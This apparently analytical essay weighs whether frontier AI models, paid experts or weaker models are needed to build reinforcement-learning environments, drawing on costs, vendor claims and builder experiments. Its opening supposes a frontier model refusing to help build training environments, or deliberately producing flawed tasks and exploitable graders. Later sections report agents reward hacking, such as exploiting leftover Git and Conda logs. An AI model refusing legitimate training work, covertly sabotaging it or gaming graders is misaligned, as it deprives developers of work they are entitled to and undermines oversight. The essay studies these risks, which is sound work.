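A developer whose model refused to help would mainly lose time and money. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and the question covered research work in general. The developer would lose less than that gain, because it could switch to an older model, an open-weight one or, if the terms allowed, a rival's.

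A developer could also buy environments. Scale AI promises delivery within weeks. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies are selling roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments, to Chinese laboratories. Some of these laboratories reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products are good. But vendors' engineers use coding agents too, so a model that refused to help anyone build environments would slow the vendors as well as the developer.

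Bad help from a model could be worse than a refusal, because a developer may not notice it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in an April 2026 post on its blog, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that it isn't easy to verify whether an environment is reasonable. He also thought it was unclear how much harm it would do if a fairly large share of environments were quite flawed.

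How much harm a flawed task does probably depends on the flaw. Broken or overly easy tasks that slip past the usual checks waste computing power, which Mechanize puts at about $2,400 per task, so a thousand worthless tasks would cost about $2.4 million. An exploitable grader is more dangerous. If the agent can't do a task but finds a way to cheat once in 20 attempts, its pass rate is 5%. A developer would hope to see that rate on a good hard task, so a filter based on pass rates would keep the flawed one.

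Any of this can happen without the model intending it. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 consistently skipped parts of long research tasks, and that newer models still tended to treat their work as finished too early. A model could also do the same kind of damage on purpose, and it would be hard to tell apart from a careless one.

### Greenblatt's 2025 argument and the replies

In September 2025, Greenblatt discussed automated environment building in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt argued that better environments had probably driven much of the recent progress already, so further improvements would help to continue the trend but probably wouldn't cause a jump above it. This was a response to people who argued that AI companies had been training on poor environments and that progress would jump once they got good ones.

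Greenblatt saw no reason to expect a threshold, contrary to the counterargument that models would soon cross one and start building high-quality environments for themselves. Before models could do the job alone, they would help people build mediocre environments, and the effect would grow gradually. A feedback loop in which models generate their own training material could in principle accelerate progress, but Greenblatt saw little evidence that this had happened over the previous year.

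Greenblatt also guessed that models were about three years from being able to make a good new class of environment mostly alone. This guess assumed that engineers take a few days to make one, so a model might need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. METR measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which suggests that models are progressing faster than Greenblatt expected, although METR's usual measure requires success only half the time.

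A reader of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* on Redwood Research's blog asked why Greenblatt gave automation so little weight when it was a plausible route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. The reader doubted that models were many years from writing, for example, most of the infrastructure that lets GPT play Pokémon. A more skeptical commenter wrote that companies could already collect existing tool servers and train agents to use them with little human work, but that this hadn't produced much value. A third reader thought it depended on the environment, since DeepMind's Genie 3 might already generate video-game worlds cheaply. Greenblatt replied that the post was mostly about agentic software engineering and that Genie didn't matter for that.

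The longest exchange was about the cost of computing. Greenblatt estimated that a long attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1. A commenter called jsd pointed out that Mechanize assumed $7.50, for 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. With 64 attempts in each of five training runs, that gives Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task. The more a developer spends on computing for each task, the more sense it makes to pay a person to build the task well.

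Greenblatt replied that many training tasks are smaller and that public prices overstate what companies pay for computing. Greenblatt also expected companies to spend about ten times less on environments than on the computing used to train with them, because they can buy more computing quickly but can't scale up good environments as fast. That limit supports the claim that people are too slow. But according to a calculation in the original post, a twentieth of a large company's spending could reach $1 billion, enough for 100,000 environments at $10,000 each.

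### Positions in 2026

Greenblatt now gives AI labour a larger role. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that human experts had driven much of AI's progress by putting their judgement into environments and worked examples, and cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt answered that environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers knew better which ones they wanted and how to structure them, and because they used huge amounts of AI labour to build them. He said models are "actually pretty good" at making environments once they have some sense of what the environment should be.

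Greenblatt then compared two imaginary training pipelines. Mythos 5 would build one using the best current methods, data from the internet and very few human experts. The other would have many experts but only the methods of 2024. Greenblatt expected the pipeline with current methods to do quite well, but wasn't sure whether Mythos could use it to produce a model more capable than itself. Neither speaker had evidence on this last question, which is the one that matters most to a frontier developer.

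Anthropic likewise reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. If the same is true of building environments, a frontier model can do most of the building while people decide what to build. ChinaTalk expects models to take over the older types of environment first. Once an environment that trains agents to make slides has been on sale for long enough, a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra build one rather than buy it.

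None of these sources claims that frontier models are indispensable. Greenblatt's claim is about what drives progress now, and frontier models could contribute a lot to that progress even if there is a slower route without them.

### The claims behind the view

For a frontier model's cooperation to be necessary, and not merely useful, several factual claims would have to hold:

- Weaker builders can't make tasks that are hard for the right reasons, even when they can measure each draft on the agent in training and revise it.
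- Neither people nor weaker models, separately or together, can build large, consistent worlds fast enough to keep up with new releases.
- Weaker attackers miss flaws that the agent will exploit, even when they can read the grader's code and have instructions to break it.
- The flaws that remain do enough damage to stop training from producing a better model, instead of just making it more expensive.

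## The case that skilled people are what is needed

A developer that can't get a frontier model's help can pay people instead. Mechanize and Mercor, two companies that sell environments, argue that skilled people are the better choice anyway. Mechanize says that training on a bad task wastes more money than the builder saved by making it cheaply. Mercor says that a model can't reliably mark work at the limit of its own ability. Both companies profit if developers agree, so it helps to compare their claims with market prices, interviews across the industry and how the companies themselves work.

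### Why a cheap task can be expensive

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, began with the price of running a model. In August 2025, customers paid $15 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from Grok 4, then a leading model. Mechanize took this as the true cost of computing, because a company can't sell the computing power it uses for training. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task ran to about 20,000 tokens, but in Mechanize's experience attempts at the newest training tasks already averaged about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year, which would soon bring them to 500,000. With 64 attempts per task, as in the training of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the cost is

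500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480 per task per run

Developers reuse tasks in several research and production runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400. Mechanize also advised that paying much less than about $500 for a task was already inefficient. The same calculation with 100,000 tokens gives a similar figure, $480 over five uses.

The next step in the argument is that tasks and computing are complements, so a shortage of one wastes spending on the other. A laboratory about to spend $2,400 on training with a task gains little by paying only $100 for the task. Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected laboratories to move from automatically generated tasks and cheap contractors to full-time experts who spend months building context. Mechanize sells tasks of this kind,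 and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

The strength of the argument depends on how much better the expensive tasks are, and the essay gives no data on that. Suppose that half of all $100 tasks teach the agent something, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks. If training costs $2,400 per task, each useful task costs $5,000 in total when using $100 tasks and about $3,800 when using $1,000 tasks. If training costs only $240 per task, the totals are $680 and about $1,400, so the $100 tasks are cheaper overall. With these invented success rates, the two options cost the same when training costs about $1,000 per task. Estimates of the real training cost fall on both sides of that figure. Greenblatt estimated $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, and a reader of Redwood Research's blog thought this was too low by a factor of 10 to 100.

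A developer can also discover that a task is useless without spending the full $2,400. Eight screening attempts at Mechanize's price of $7.50 each cost $60 and would expose most tasks that are impossible or trivially easy. They are much less likely to expose a grader that the agent will learn to cheat months later. The arithmetic is therefore a stronger argument for careful graders than for expensive tasks in general. It also doesn't show that the builder must be a person, since a model that could make equally good tasks for $50 would be the better buy.

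### Prices since the forecast

The best public evidence on the market in early 2026 comes from Barber and Denain. They consulted 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier laboratories and newer AI developers, nine in calls and nine by text or email. Several, including a start-up founder and a researcher at a newer developer, said tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Two founders separately said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. The sample is small and the interviewees are anonymous, but buyers and sellers gave similar figures.

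Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which hires professionals to build training material for AI developers, gave newer figures in Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. He gave $2,000 as an example price for a legal task and a full range of $50 to $10,000. He also said some frontier laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, that would cost $100 million a month. Mercor's total revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, or $167 million a month, so either very few customers buy on that scale or most of the tasks cost much less.

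The price forecast was roughly right for the better tasks, although $2,000 is at the low end of "a few thousand" and some tasks still sell for $50. Laboratories still use generated tasks. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, used about 800,000 tasks made by planting bugs. Mechanize had also declared the end of low-paid data work in general. Perrigo (2025) disputed that claim the same month in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, published in TIME.

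The predicted move to experts has happened, but most of them don't seem to be permanent staff. Mercor's network supplied 2.5 million hours of expert work in one quarter, about as much as 4,800 people working full time. Kourabi and Patel report that contracts for such work usually last at least a quarter and may be part-time. Some developers have brought more of this work in-house. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that this avoids the vendor's margin, keeps training priorities secret and uses the developer's own expertise in fields such as AI research.

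Google may buy a whole team of specialists. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) relays a Business Insider report from August that Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize, or over $40 million per employee. The price presumably also covers the company's existing tasks and tools, and perhaps the benefit of taking a supplier away from rivals, so it doesn't measure the value of the engineers' skill alone.

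Overall spending has grown too. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a Scale AI executive said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. But computing still costs far more than environments. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The two figures are for different companies, and the $19 billion covers much more than reinforcement learning.

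At the Sequoia Capital event, Foody described a run in which Mercor trained GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, on 1,800 professional tasks. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The run used about $500,000 of computing, or about $280 per task. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, seven times as much as the computing, so buying them for a single run of this size would be hard to justify on Mechanize's own reasoning. Buying them makes more sense if several customers share the tasks or if the model is larger and more expensive to train. The gain is good evidence that tasks designed by experts can teach a model a lot. Foody gave no result for a similar set designed by a model, so this run doesn't show that the experts were necessary.

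### What people contribute

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. When describing who builds good tasks, they talked less about machine-learning expertise than about knowledge of the subject, skill at writing instructions for models, and a sense of how people actually use the software. One thought the best candidates were people who had created benchmarks that others use.

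In Mercor's legal environment, lawyers supply the knowledge of the subject. Lawyers from large firms such as Latham & Watkins start with a project they have worked on and outline the messages, emails and other documents it would involve, down to the file sizes. Models do much of the work of filling in the outline, and the documents go into copies of Google's office software. The lawyers then write questions, such as the maximum liability of a particular tanker company under an oil pollution law, and a rubric for marking the answers. Mercor tests the rubric by having the model it wants to improve make ten attempts. People and quality-control software then check whether the scores match the intended goals.

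The rubric is the hardest part. Someone writing one for a slide deck has to anticipate perhaps ten different decks that would be good and dozens of possible mistakes. Foody thinks a model can't do this reliably for its own work. In Foody's example, a developer trying to improve Claude Fable might find that Fable gets half the criteria wrong, which would make the scores too noisy for training. But that fraction is an illustration, not a measurement, and the example concerns a model judging itself without help.

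Foody allows several exceptions. Mathematics has clear right answers. In cybersecurity an attacking agent and a defending agent can test each other, so people matter more for making the setting realistic than for grading. A weaker model can learn from tasks written by a stronger one without an expert. Some kinds of coding are also an exception, which is awkward for Mechanize because it charges for human judgement about code.

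The two companies probably have different coding tasks in mind. Existing tests can show whether a bug is gone, but not whether the code is well designed. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) gives the example of an infrastructure engineer, whose systems have to survive component failures, resist attack and cope with growth. An agent rewarded in training only for passing simple tests may never learn to build such a system. Experienced engineers know what tends to go wrong, and much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't write it all down.

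People also judge whether a task is fair. Mechanize's engineers do this by reading records of failed attempts, as they did with the agent that pushed its work to the wrong copy of a repository. For a task that no model has solved, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested a blind solve, in which a second expert attempts the task without seeing the reference solution. If the expert succeeds, the developer knows that the instructions are sufficient and that the grader accepts at least one independent solution. This check doesn't need a model as strong as the agent. However, later audits found faults even in benchmarks that experts had checked.

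### Contractors and permanent staff

A contractor may know far more about law or medicine than anyone at an AI company but very little about what agents can do. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that even highly skilled contractors fall short if they work only occasionally, because building tasks for long jobs takes continuous attention over months. This is consistent with how Mechanize trains new staff. Their early ideas are usually too easy for current agents, so the company checks in with them every day, compared with once or twice a week for established engineers.

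Contractors' incentives are another difficulty. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't especially hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said that this was what limited the company's revenue. A researcher at one of the newer developers wondered how a manager can be sure that contractors aren't just using language models, or that anyone has verified their work. A contractor paid by the task can use a model to cut ten hours of work to one, and the buyer may not notice until the grader fails.

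Permanent staff also face this kind of pressure. Mechanize judges its engineers mainly by how many tasks they finish in a month, and relies on reviewers to keep the quality up. A small permanent team also can't cover every profession. Such a team works well for software because one engineer can write tasks for many repositories, but a developer that wants tasks in law, medicine and accounting needs at least three sets of experts and may not need any of them for long.

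### What people would cost without models

Most of the people in this trade already depend on models. Foody says that experts filling in a data room should use Claude or ChatGPT, just as a lawyer writing a memo should. Mechanize strongly encourages applicants to use AI tools in its hiring test, which gives them three hours to build a web application. Foody and the researcher who worried about contractors don't necessarily disagree. A lawyer who outlines routine emails and has a model fill them in saves time. The buyer is paying for the expert's judgement, though, and doesn't get it if a contractor secretly has a model write the rubric.

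Nobody seems to have published the cost of building a modern environment without help from language models, but it can be roughly estimated. For software, the estimate starts from Mechanize's figure of a week per task, or $6,000 to $8,000 in salary. Foody's example of a professional task takes ten hours at $150 an hour. Suppose the same work takes two to four times as long without models. Four times is the speed-up from Anthropic's staff poll, which Anthropic considers too high. Two times allows for that, and for the possibility that models save less time on checking graders than on writing code.

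| Work | With models | Without models (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| One software task | 1 week, $6,000–$8,000 | 2–4 weeks, $12,000–$32,000 |
| 25,000 software tasks | 500 working years | 1,000–2,000 working years |
| One professional task | 10 hours, $1,500 | 20–40 hours, $3,000–$6,000 |
| 50,000 professional tasks | 500,000 hours | 1–2 million hours |

The 25,000 software tasks are about as many as DeepSeek mined for its V3.2 model. Building that many without models would cost roughly $300 million to $800 million in salaries, or 2% to 4% of OpenAI's projected computing budget. A large developer could afford this, but finding and managing more than a thousand suitable engineers would be harder, given that Mechanize has only about 35 people. The 50,000 professional tasks, which Foody says one laboratory might order in a month, would take more hours than Mercor's network supplied in an average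 month of that quarter.

These totals may be too high. DeepSeek's tasks came from an automatic pipeline, and a developer might need far fewer if experts made each one. On the same assumptions, Mercor's 1,800 tasks would take 36,000 to 72,000 hours, which is a year's work for 18 to 36 people. A large simulated company also costs less per task when many tasks share it. If each of Cirrus Sleep's 1,100 files took an expert an hour, writing them all would cost $165,000, or about $330 for each of the company's 500 tasks. Ordinary scripts could produce some of the ledgers and payroll records without a language model.

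For the longest tasks, though, a factor of four may be too low, because someone has to find out why the agent failed. The developer can always run the agent it is training, but an attempt of 500,000 tokens is about 375,000 words, which would take a person about 21 hours to read at 300 words a minute. Training generates 64 such attempts per task in each run. Without any model, people could search for suspicious commands and read short extracts, but they would miss a lot of what happened.

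Few developers would face this extreme case. If a frontier model refused to help, they could still use an older or open-weight model to summarise attempts and write routine code, and spend their own time on the rubric and on judging fairness. The realistic figure lies between the table's two columns.

### How long people remain the bottleneck

Besiroglu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts' tacit knowledge was "now the bottleneck" to progress. That may change, and Mechanize itself expects to automate more of the work. Foody reports that experts write rubrics much more efficiently when an AI assistant can explain what happened in an attempt at a task. Kourabi and Patel expected rubrics written entirely by models to become more reliable as models improved.

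Foody's main argument for people is that measuring a model's limits takes someone whose abilities go beyond them. That argument also applies in each field only until the model overtakes human experts. One reply is that a builder doesn't have to outperform the agent. A lawyer who invented the documents knows which clause contains the trap, and so can mark an answer from an agent that reads contracts better than any lawyer. But a weaker model that built the task would have the same advantage.

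Longer tasks will make human checking slow and expensive well before models overtake experts in every field. Foody expects developers to want tasks that would take a person 100 or 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, one blind solve of a 1,000-hour task would cost $150,000 and occupy an expert for about six months. If the length of tasks models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will more than double before the expert finishes.

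## The case that weaker models are enough

Weaker models may be enough because making a task can take less ability than solving it. A lawyer who hides a trap in a contract, for example, already knows where it is, while the reader has to find it. If the same holds for training environments, a model could build tasks that it would fail itself, and a developer could train a frontier agent without using another frontier model to build the tasks.

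*RLVE* (2025), a paper on training environments for reasoning problems, describes a Sudoku builder that starts with a complete, valid grid and blanks out some cells. That takes a few lines of code, and checking an answer requires only the rules of the game. Finding the missing digits can take an impractically long search, but the builder never has to run it. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, concludes that a simple checker can give accurate feedback to a much stronger agent if the results are easy to check.

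### Starting from the answer

In software, a repository whose tests all pass can serve as the finished grid. The builder plants a bug in it, and removing that bug is a known solution.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Gym*, did this to whole operating environments. They installed 29 Python repositories in containers and confirmed that the tests passed. A model then wrote instructions for making some of the tests fail, and an agent spent about 15 minutes carrying them out. In one case the agent overwrote part of two system libraries that the data-analysis package pandas relies on. Imports and basic Linux commands failed, although the repository's own code was fine. The agent needed only a few commands to cause this, but whoever repairs it has to work back from the error messages to a damaged library. The pipeline discarded any attempt that left every test passing, and 4,066 sets of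 instructions produced 1,655 tasks.

Knowing that a task can be solved matters more to a weak builder than to a strong one. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes Endless Terminals, a pipeline that has a frontier model attempt each new task 16 times and keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds. This filter removes about half of the tasks that reach it. A builder with only a weak solver would also lose the hardest solvable tasks, which a frontier agent needs, because the solver would fail them. A builder that creates tasks by damaging a working system can skip this step, because the original system shows that a solution exists.

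Pipelines can also start from the answer when they build tasks that use business software. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) first assembles a sequence of tool calls in which one call's output can serve as another's input. It then runs the sequence on a simulated database and saves the final state for the grader to compare with the agent's result. A model then rewrites the user's request so that it contains only the information an agent needs. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that writes each task together with a program that solves it, then runs the program to correct the task's description.

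For research tasks, the builder can hide a fact. *LakeQA* (2026) says that human annotators wrote the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, by starting with a fact and adding conditions until it was the only answer. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) gives an example of this type of question, which asks about a literary work whose author's parent was the first professor of a field in their country. A proposed answer is quick to check, but the clues are almost useless as search terms. A model could use the same method with a fact it had placed in a simulated company's files.

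### Where the difficulty comes from

A task with a known answer can still be easy, but a weak builder can add difficulty by joining easy steps together. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 build tasks on a simulated desktop, with a second model placing the mouse clicks. The builder proposed a simple step, carried it out in at most ten actions, looked at the screen and added another, without planning the whole task in advance. If it finished only part of a step, a model rewrote the description to match what it had done. A model then merged up to six steps into one instruction that left out the details. For comparison, the team had GPT-4.1 write a long task all at once and then try to complete it. An agent running the stronger GPT-5.1 attempted the tasks that survived.

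| How GPT-4.1 built the task | Builder produced a working solution | GPT-5.1 agent solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| In one go, 5–10 actions | 64% | 60% |
| In one go, 10–20 actions | 33% | 51% |
| In one go, 20–30 actions | 11% | 48% |
| One simple step | 65% | 62% |
| Three steps joined | 57% | 20% |
| Six steps joined | 52% | 14% |

When GPT-4.1 wrote long tasks directly, it could rarely solve them, and the few it could solve weren't very hard for the stronger agent. Joining steps made the tasks much harder for the agent but barely affected the builder. A model judged these attempts, and human reviewers agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time. People solved 70% of a sample of 20 six-step tasks, so most of these tasks are probably fair.

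Length alone could explain the agent's decline, though. If an agent completes each step 62% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete six in a row only about 6% of the time. The joined tasks are a useful test of whether an agent can complete a series of steps without a mistake, but they may not contain any step that is difficult for a frontier agent.

A builder can also make hard tasks from software that people have already written. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model deletes large pieces of a real repository or undoes past changes while keeping the project runnable, and the agent has to rebuild what is missing. Deleting a module takes seconds, even if a team spent months writing it. Wei and colleagues illustrate the value of outside material by imagining a person who could learn only from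 a Python interpreter. That person might master the language but would never acquire the knowledge contained in real programs. Their builder and agent are the same model, so the paper shows how the method works but doesn't test it with a builder weaker than its agent.

The builder also has information that the agent lacks, including which module the builder deleted, the grader and the reference solution. In *Skill2Env* (2026), the builder leaves the evidence an agent needs inside the environment and keeps the expected results and the reasoning behind them outside it. A weak model that has this reasoning can often write a test for a result it could not have worked out itself.

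Researchers had one learner set tasks for another well before today's agents. In asymmetric self-play, which OpenAI applied to robotics in 2021, a proposer earns reward when a solver fails its task. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to language models, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes later versions in which one model is often both proposer and solver. A separate line of research, automatic curriculum design, generates practice levels for simulated agents and selects the most useful ones.

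### Many tries and a filter

A weak model will still produce many broken tasks, but it can make up for this by trying more often and keeping only the tasks that pass a filter, such as an execution check. How well this works depends on the filter.

Suppose a weak builder makes a valid task in 10% of tries and a strong builder in 50%. Both use a filter that accepts 95% of valid tasks and 5% of invalid ones. The last two rows of the table show a better filter, which accepts only 1% of invalid tasks.

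| Per 1,000 tries | Weak builder | Strong builder |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tasks accepted | 95 | 475 |
| Invalid tasks accepted (5% filter) | 45 | 25 |
| Valid share of the accepted set (5% filter) | 68% | 95% |
| Invalid tasks accepted (1% filter) | 9 | 5 |
| Valid share of the accepted set (1% filter) | 91% | 99% |

In general, if a builder's tasks are valid with probability p, and the filter accepts a share t of valid tasks and f of invalid ones, the valid share of the accepted set is

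pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Iyengar (2026) derives the same ratio in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for a model that generates many answers and submits one that a checker accepts. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of tries. With five times as many tries, the weak builder can match the strong one's output of valid tasks, but its accepted set will still be 68% valid. To reach 95%, the weak builder needs a filter that accepts no more than about 0.6% of invalid tasks. Weak builders therefore depend on good filters much more than strong builders do.

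Asking a model whether a task looks valid may not be good enough. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If a task filter made errors at those rates, only 22% of the tasks it accepted from the weak builder would be valid, compared with 71% for the strong builder. A stricter scoring model in the same review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. At those rates, 77% of the weak builder's accepted tasks would be valid, a higher share than with the 5% filter in the example. When a weak builder can easily make more attempts, it should be paired with a filter that throws away good tasks rather than one that lets bad tasks through.

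Adding more filters helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent 5% filters would bring the weak builder's set to about 98% valid. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight model judges, so more judges of the same kind would help much less. Execution checks can test separate properties. Wei and colleagues put every planted bug through seven automatic checks, one of which restores the damaged files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file wasn't needed for the bug, and the check rejects the task.

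An earlier experiment shows how a poor filter can hold back a weak model. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled many solutions to programming problems from weaker models, kept the ones that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and ran those against a larger, hidden set of tests. Many of the models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too much of the code that passed the ordinary tests was wrong.

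Those models had to solve a fixed set of problems, whereas a builder can abandon a task it can't validate and make another. It can also change its method so that more of its tasks are valid. In an experiment on automatic curriculum design from *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), a program that generated levels and goals separately got a solvable pair only 2.7% of the time. Choosing each goal to suit its level raised this to 83.4%. Building agent tasks from a known answer should likewise make more of them valid.

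### Where the argument fails

Planted bugs may be unlike natural ones. When Wei and colleagues simply told their model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. An execution check won't remove these. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes a system for producing software tasks, points out that small edits also tend not to produce faults whose symptoms appear far from their cause.

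*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using Claude Sonnet 4 as a builder. When told to plant bugs, the model produced mostly a few types. When told to add a feature without breaking anything, it sometimes broke something by accident, and those bugs were more varied, closer to the mix in real repositories, and harder for GPT-5 to fix. However, their size was less natural: they involved changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A weaker builder would presumably cause more accidental bugs, but a stronger agent might find them easy to fix.

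A small model can learn to plant realistic bugs. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 13,407 real fixes to train a 9-billion-parameter model to turn corrected code back into the faulty version. The model then planted bugs in other repositories. Three engineers compared these with real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and in 56% of comparisons they picked the planted bug as the one they would be more likely to meet in real work. Current coding agents failed more than half of the resulting tasks. Even after 200 tries on each of 50 files, 88% of the usable bugs were distinct.

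This is the best evidence here that a builder can be much weaker than the agents it challenges, but it covers only Python, and the builder learned from thousands of human fixes.

Hidden facts have a different weakness in that they can make a task tedious instead of hard. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer test of the same type as BrowseComp, screened its annotators with ten BrowseComp questions. Applicants had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and needed only two correct answers to qualify. They probably spent much of that time finding and rejecting possible answers. Agents often stop too early on such questions. In 30 of 63 cases that *From Crawled to Published* examined, the agent settled on an answer that matched only some of the clues. Training on these questions could teach an agent to be patient and check every condition. But a builder can keep lowering the pass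 rate by adding obscure clues, without requiring any new skill, and a filter based on pass rates would count the result as a harder task.

The most serious problem is that a filter can't catch a fault nobody thought to test for. When a builder creates a question by hiding a fact, its intended answer fits the clues, but other answers may fit too. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore used several models to suggest alternative answers, and removed questions with more than one valid answer. In *AutoForge*, running the tool calls confirms that they lead to the saved final state, but not that the user's request asks for that state, so a reasonable attempt may score zero.

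*CLI-Gym* had a fault of this kind that helped the agent. Strong models sometimes completed the tasks by using leftover Git data or the logs of Conda, a program that installs software, instead of diagnosing the damage. Lin and colleagues could discard those attempts because they were training a model to imitate the good ones, but reinforcement learning would have rewarded the shortcuts.

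## Experiments that change the builder

The most direct way to test whether a builder needs frontier-level ability is to keep the building procedure the same and change the model that carries it out. Several teams did this in 2026. How much the model mattered depended on whether it started from existing code or invented a world, and on whether it had been trained specifically to build environments.

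### Getting existing code to run

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) on Alibaba's Qwen team tested how well nine models could turn real code changes into working tasks. They used 320 pull requests, about 40 from each of eight groups of programming languages.

The building agent does the job described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*. It gets the code running and writes a test script that fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. Besides a command line, the agent has tools to apply and remove the fix, so it can try its script on both versions as it works. The script can run the maintainers' tests, or the agent can write new ones if those are hard to run. When the agent submits the script, the pipeline runs it on both versions and sends any failure back for correction, up to a limit such as 100 turns. On a separate set of pull requests, this cycle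 of checking and revising raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

To catch agents that just search for text from the fix, a model reads each script and rejects any that doesn't really run the code. The table gives the success rates before and after these rejections.

| Builder | Script tells the two versions apart | Script also runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Next-80A3 (specially trained) | 82.5% | 78.4% |
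| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.6% | 66.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55.6% | 48.8% |

The specially trained model has 80 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion of them at a time. It built 251 environments and Opus 4.5 built 249, so the two effectively tied. It beat Qwen3-Coder, a model six times its size from the same company, by almost 30 points, which is far too large a gap to be chance. The small model did better than Opus in C# (70% against 57.5%) and worse in Python (85% against 95%), although each of these figures is based on only about 40 pull requests.

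Among the models without special training, the closed ones did better than the open ones, so general ability clearly helps. But it doesn't precisely predict performance, since Claude Sonnet 4 beat its successor by almost nine points.

The comparison may somewhat favor the small model. It was trained only on attempts that the shortcut detector had accepted, and the test also used a shortcut detector. If the detector makes mistakes, the small model may have learned to write scripts that get past it. When superficial scripts count as successes, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4 both score higher than the small model.

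### What the special training adds

Chen and colleagues trained the small builder by rejection sampling. A model made several attempts to build each environment, the pipeline discarded the failures and the superficial scripts, and the builder learned to imitate the remaining attempts. The 320 test cases came from repositories not used in training.

Chen and colleagues don't name the model that made those attempts, and its identity matters a great deal to a developer working without a frontier model. If it was a stronger closed model, some of the small builder's skill came from a frontier model. If it was one of Qwen's own models, execution checks were enough to turn a mediocre builder into a very good one.

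The second route looks feasible, whichever one the team took. Even Qwen3-Coder, the weakest model in the table, succeeded on almost half of the pull requests. At that rate, a developer with a million pull requests could collect several hundred thousand successful attempts. Those attempts wouldn't include the repositories that Qwen3-Coder can't handle, so a builder trained on the attempts might still struggle with the hardest installations.

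The Qwen team's results don't include the small model's score before training. *DockSmith* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from before and after training for a similar job. Zhang and colleagues trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on records of successful container building. Before training, the model produced a working environment, in which the tests went from failing to passing, on 19.5% of the tasks in the Multi-Docker-Eval benchmark, and afterwards on 39.7%. With the same procedure, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 37.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.5%. The result shows that training can make up for size. But these larger models were no longer at the frontier by February 2026, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model could match the best builders of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't say which model produced their training records either.

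Training may work so well here because a builder can learn to avoid some mistakes from examples, without becoming much better at reasoning. GPT-5.1 labelled the errors in both models' attempts and counted 3,757 before training and 2,161 after. The untrained model would often add the tests to the repository and then fetch the original files again, which silently deleted the tests. Errors of this type fell by 79%. But the model's success rate on C tasks stayed at 20% after training, while the best general model's was 37.5%.

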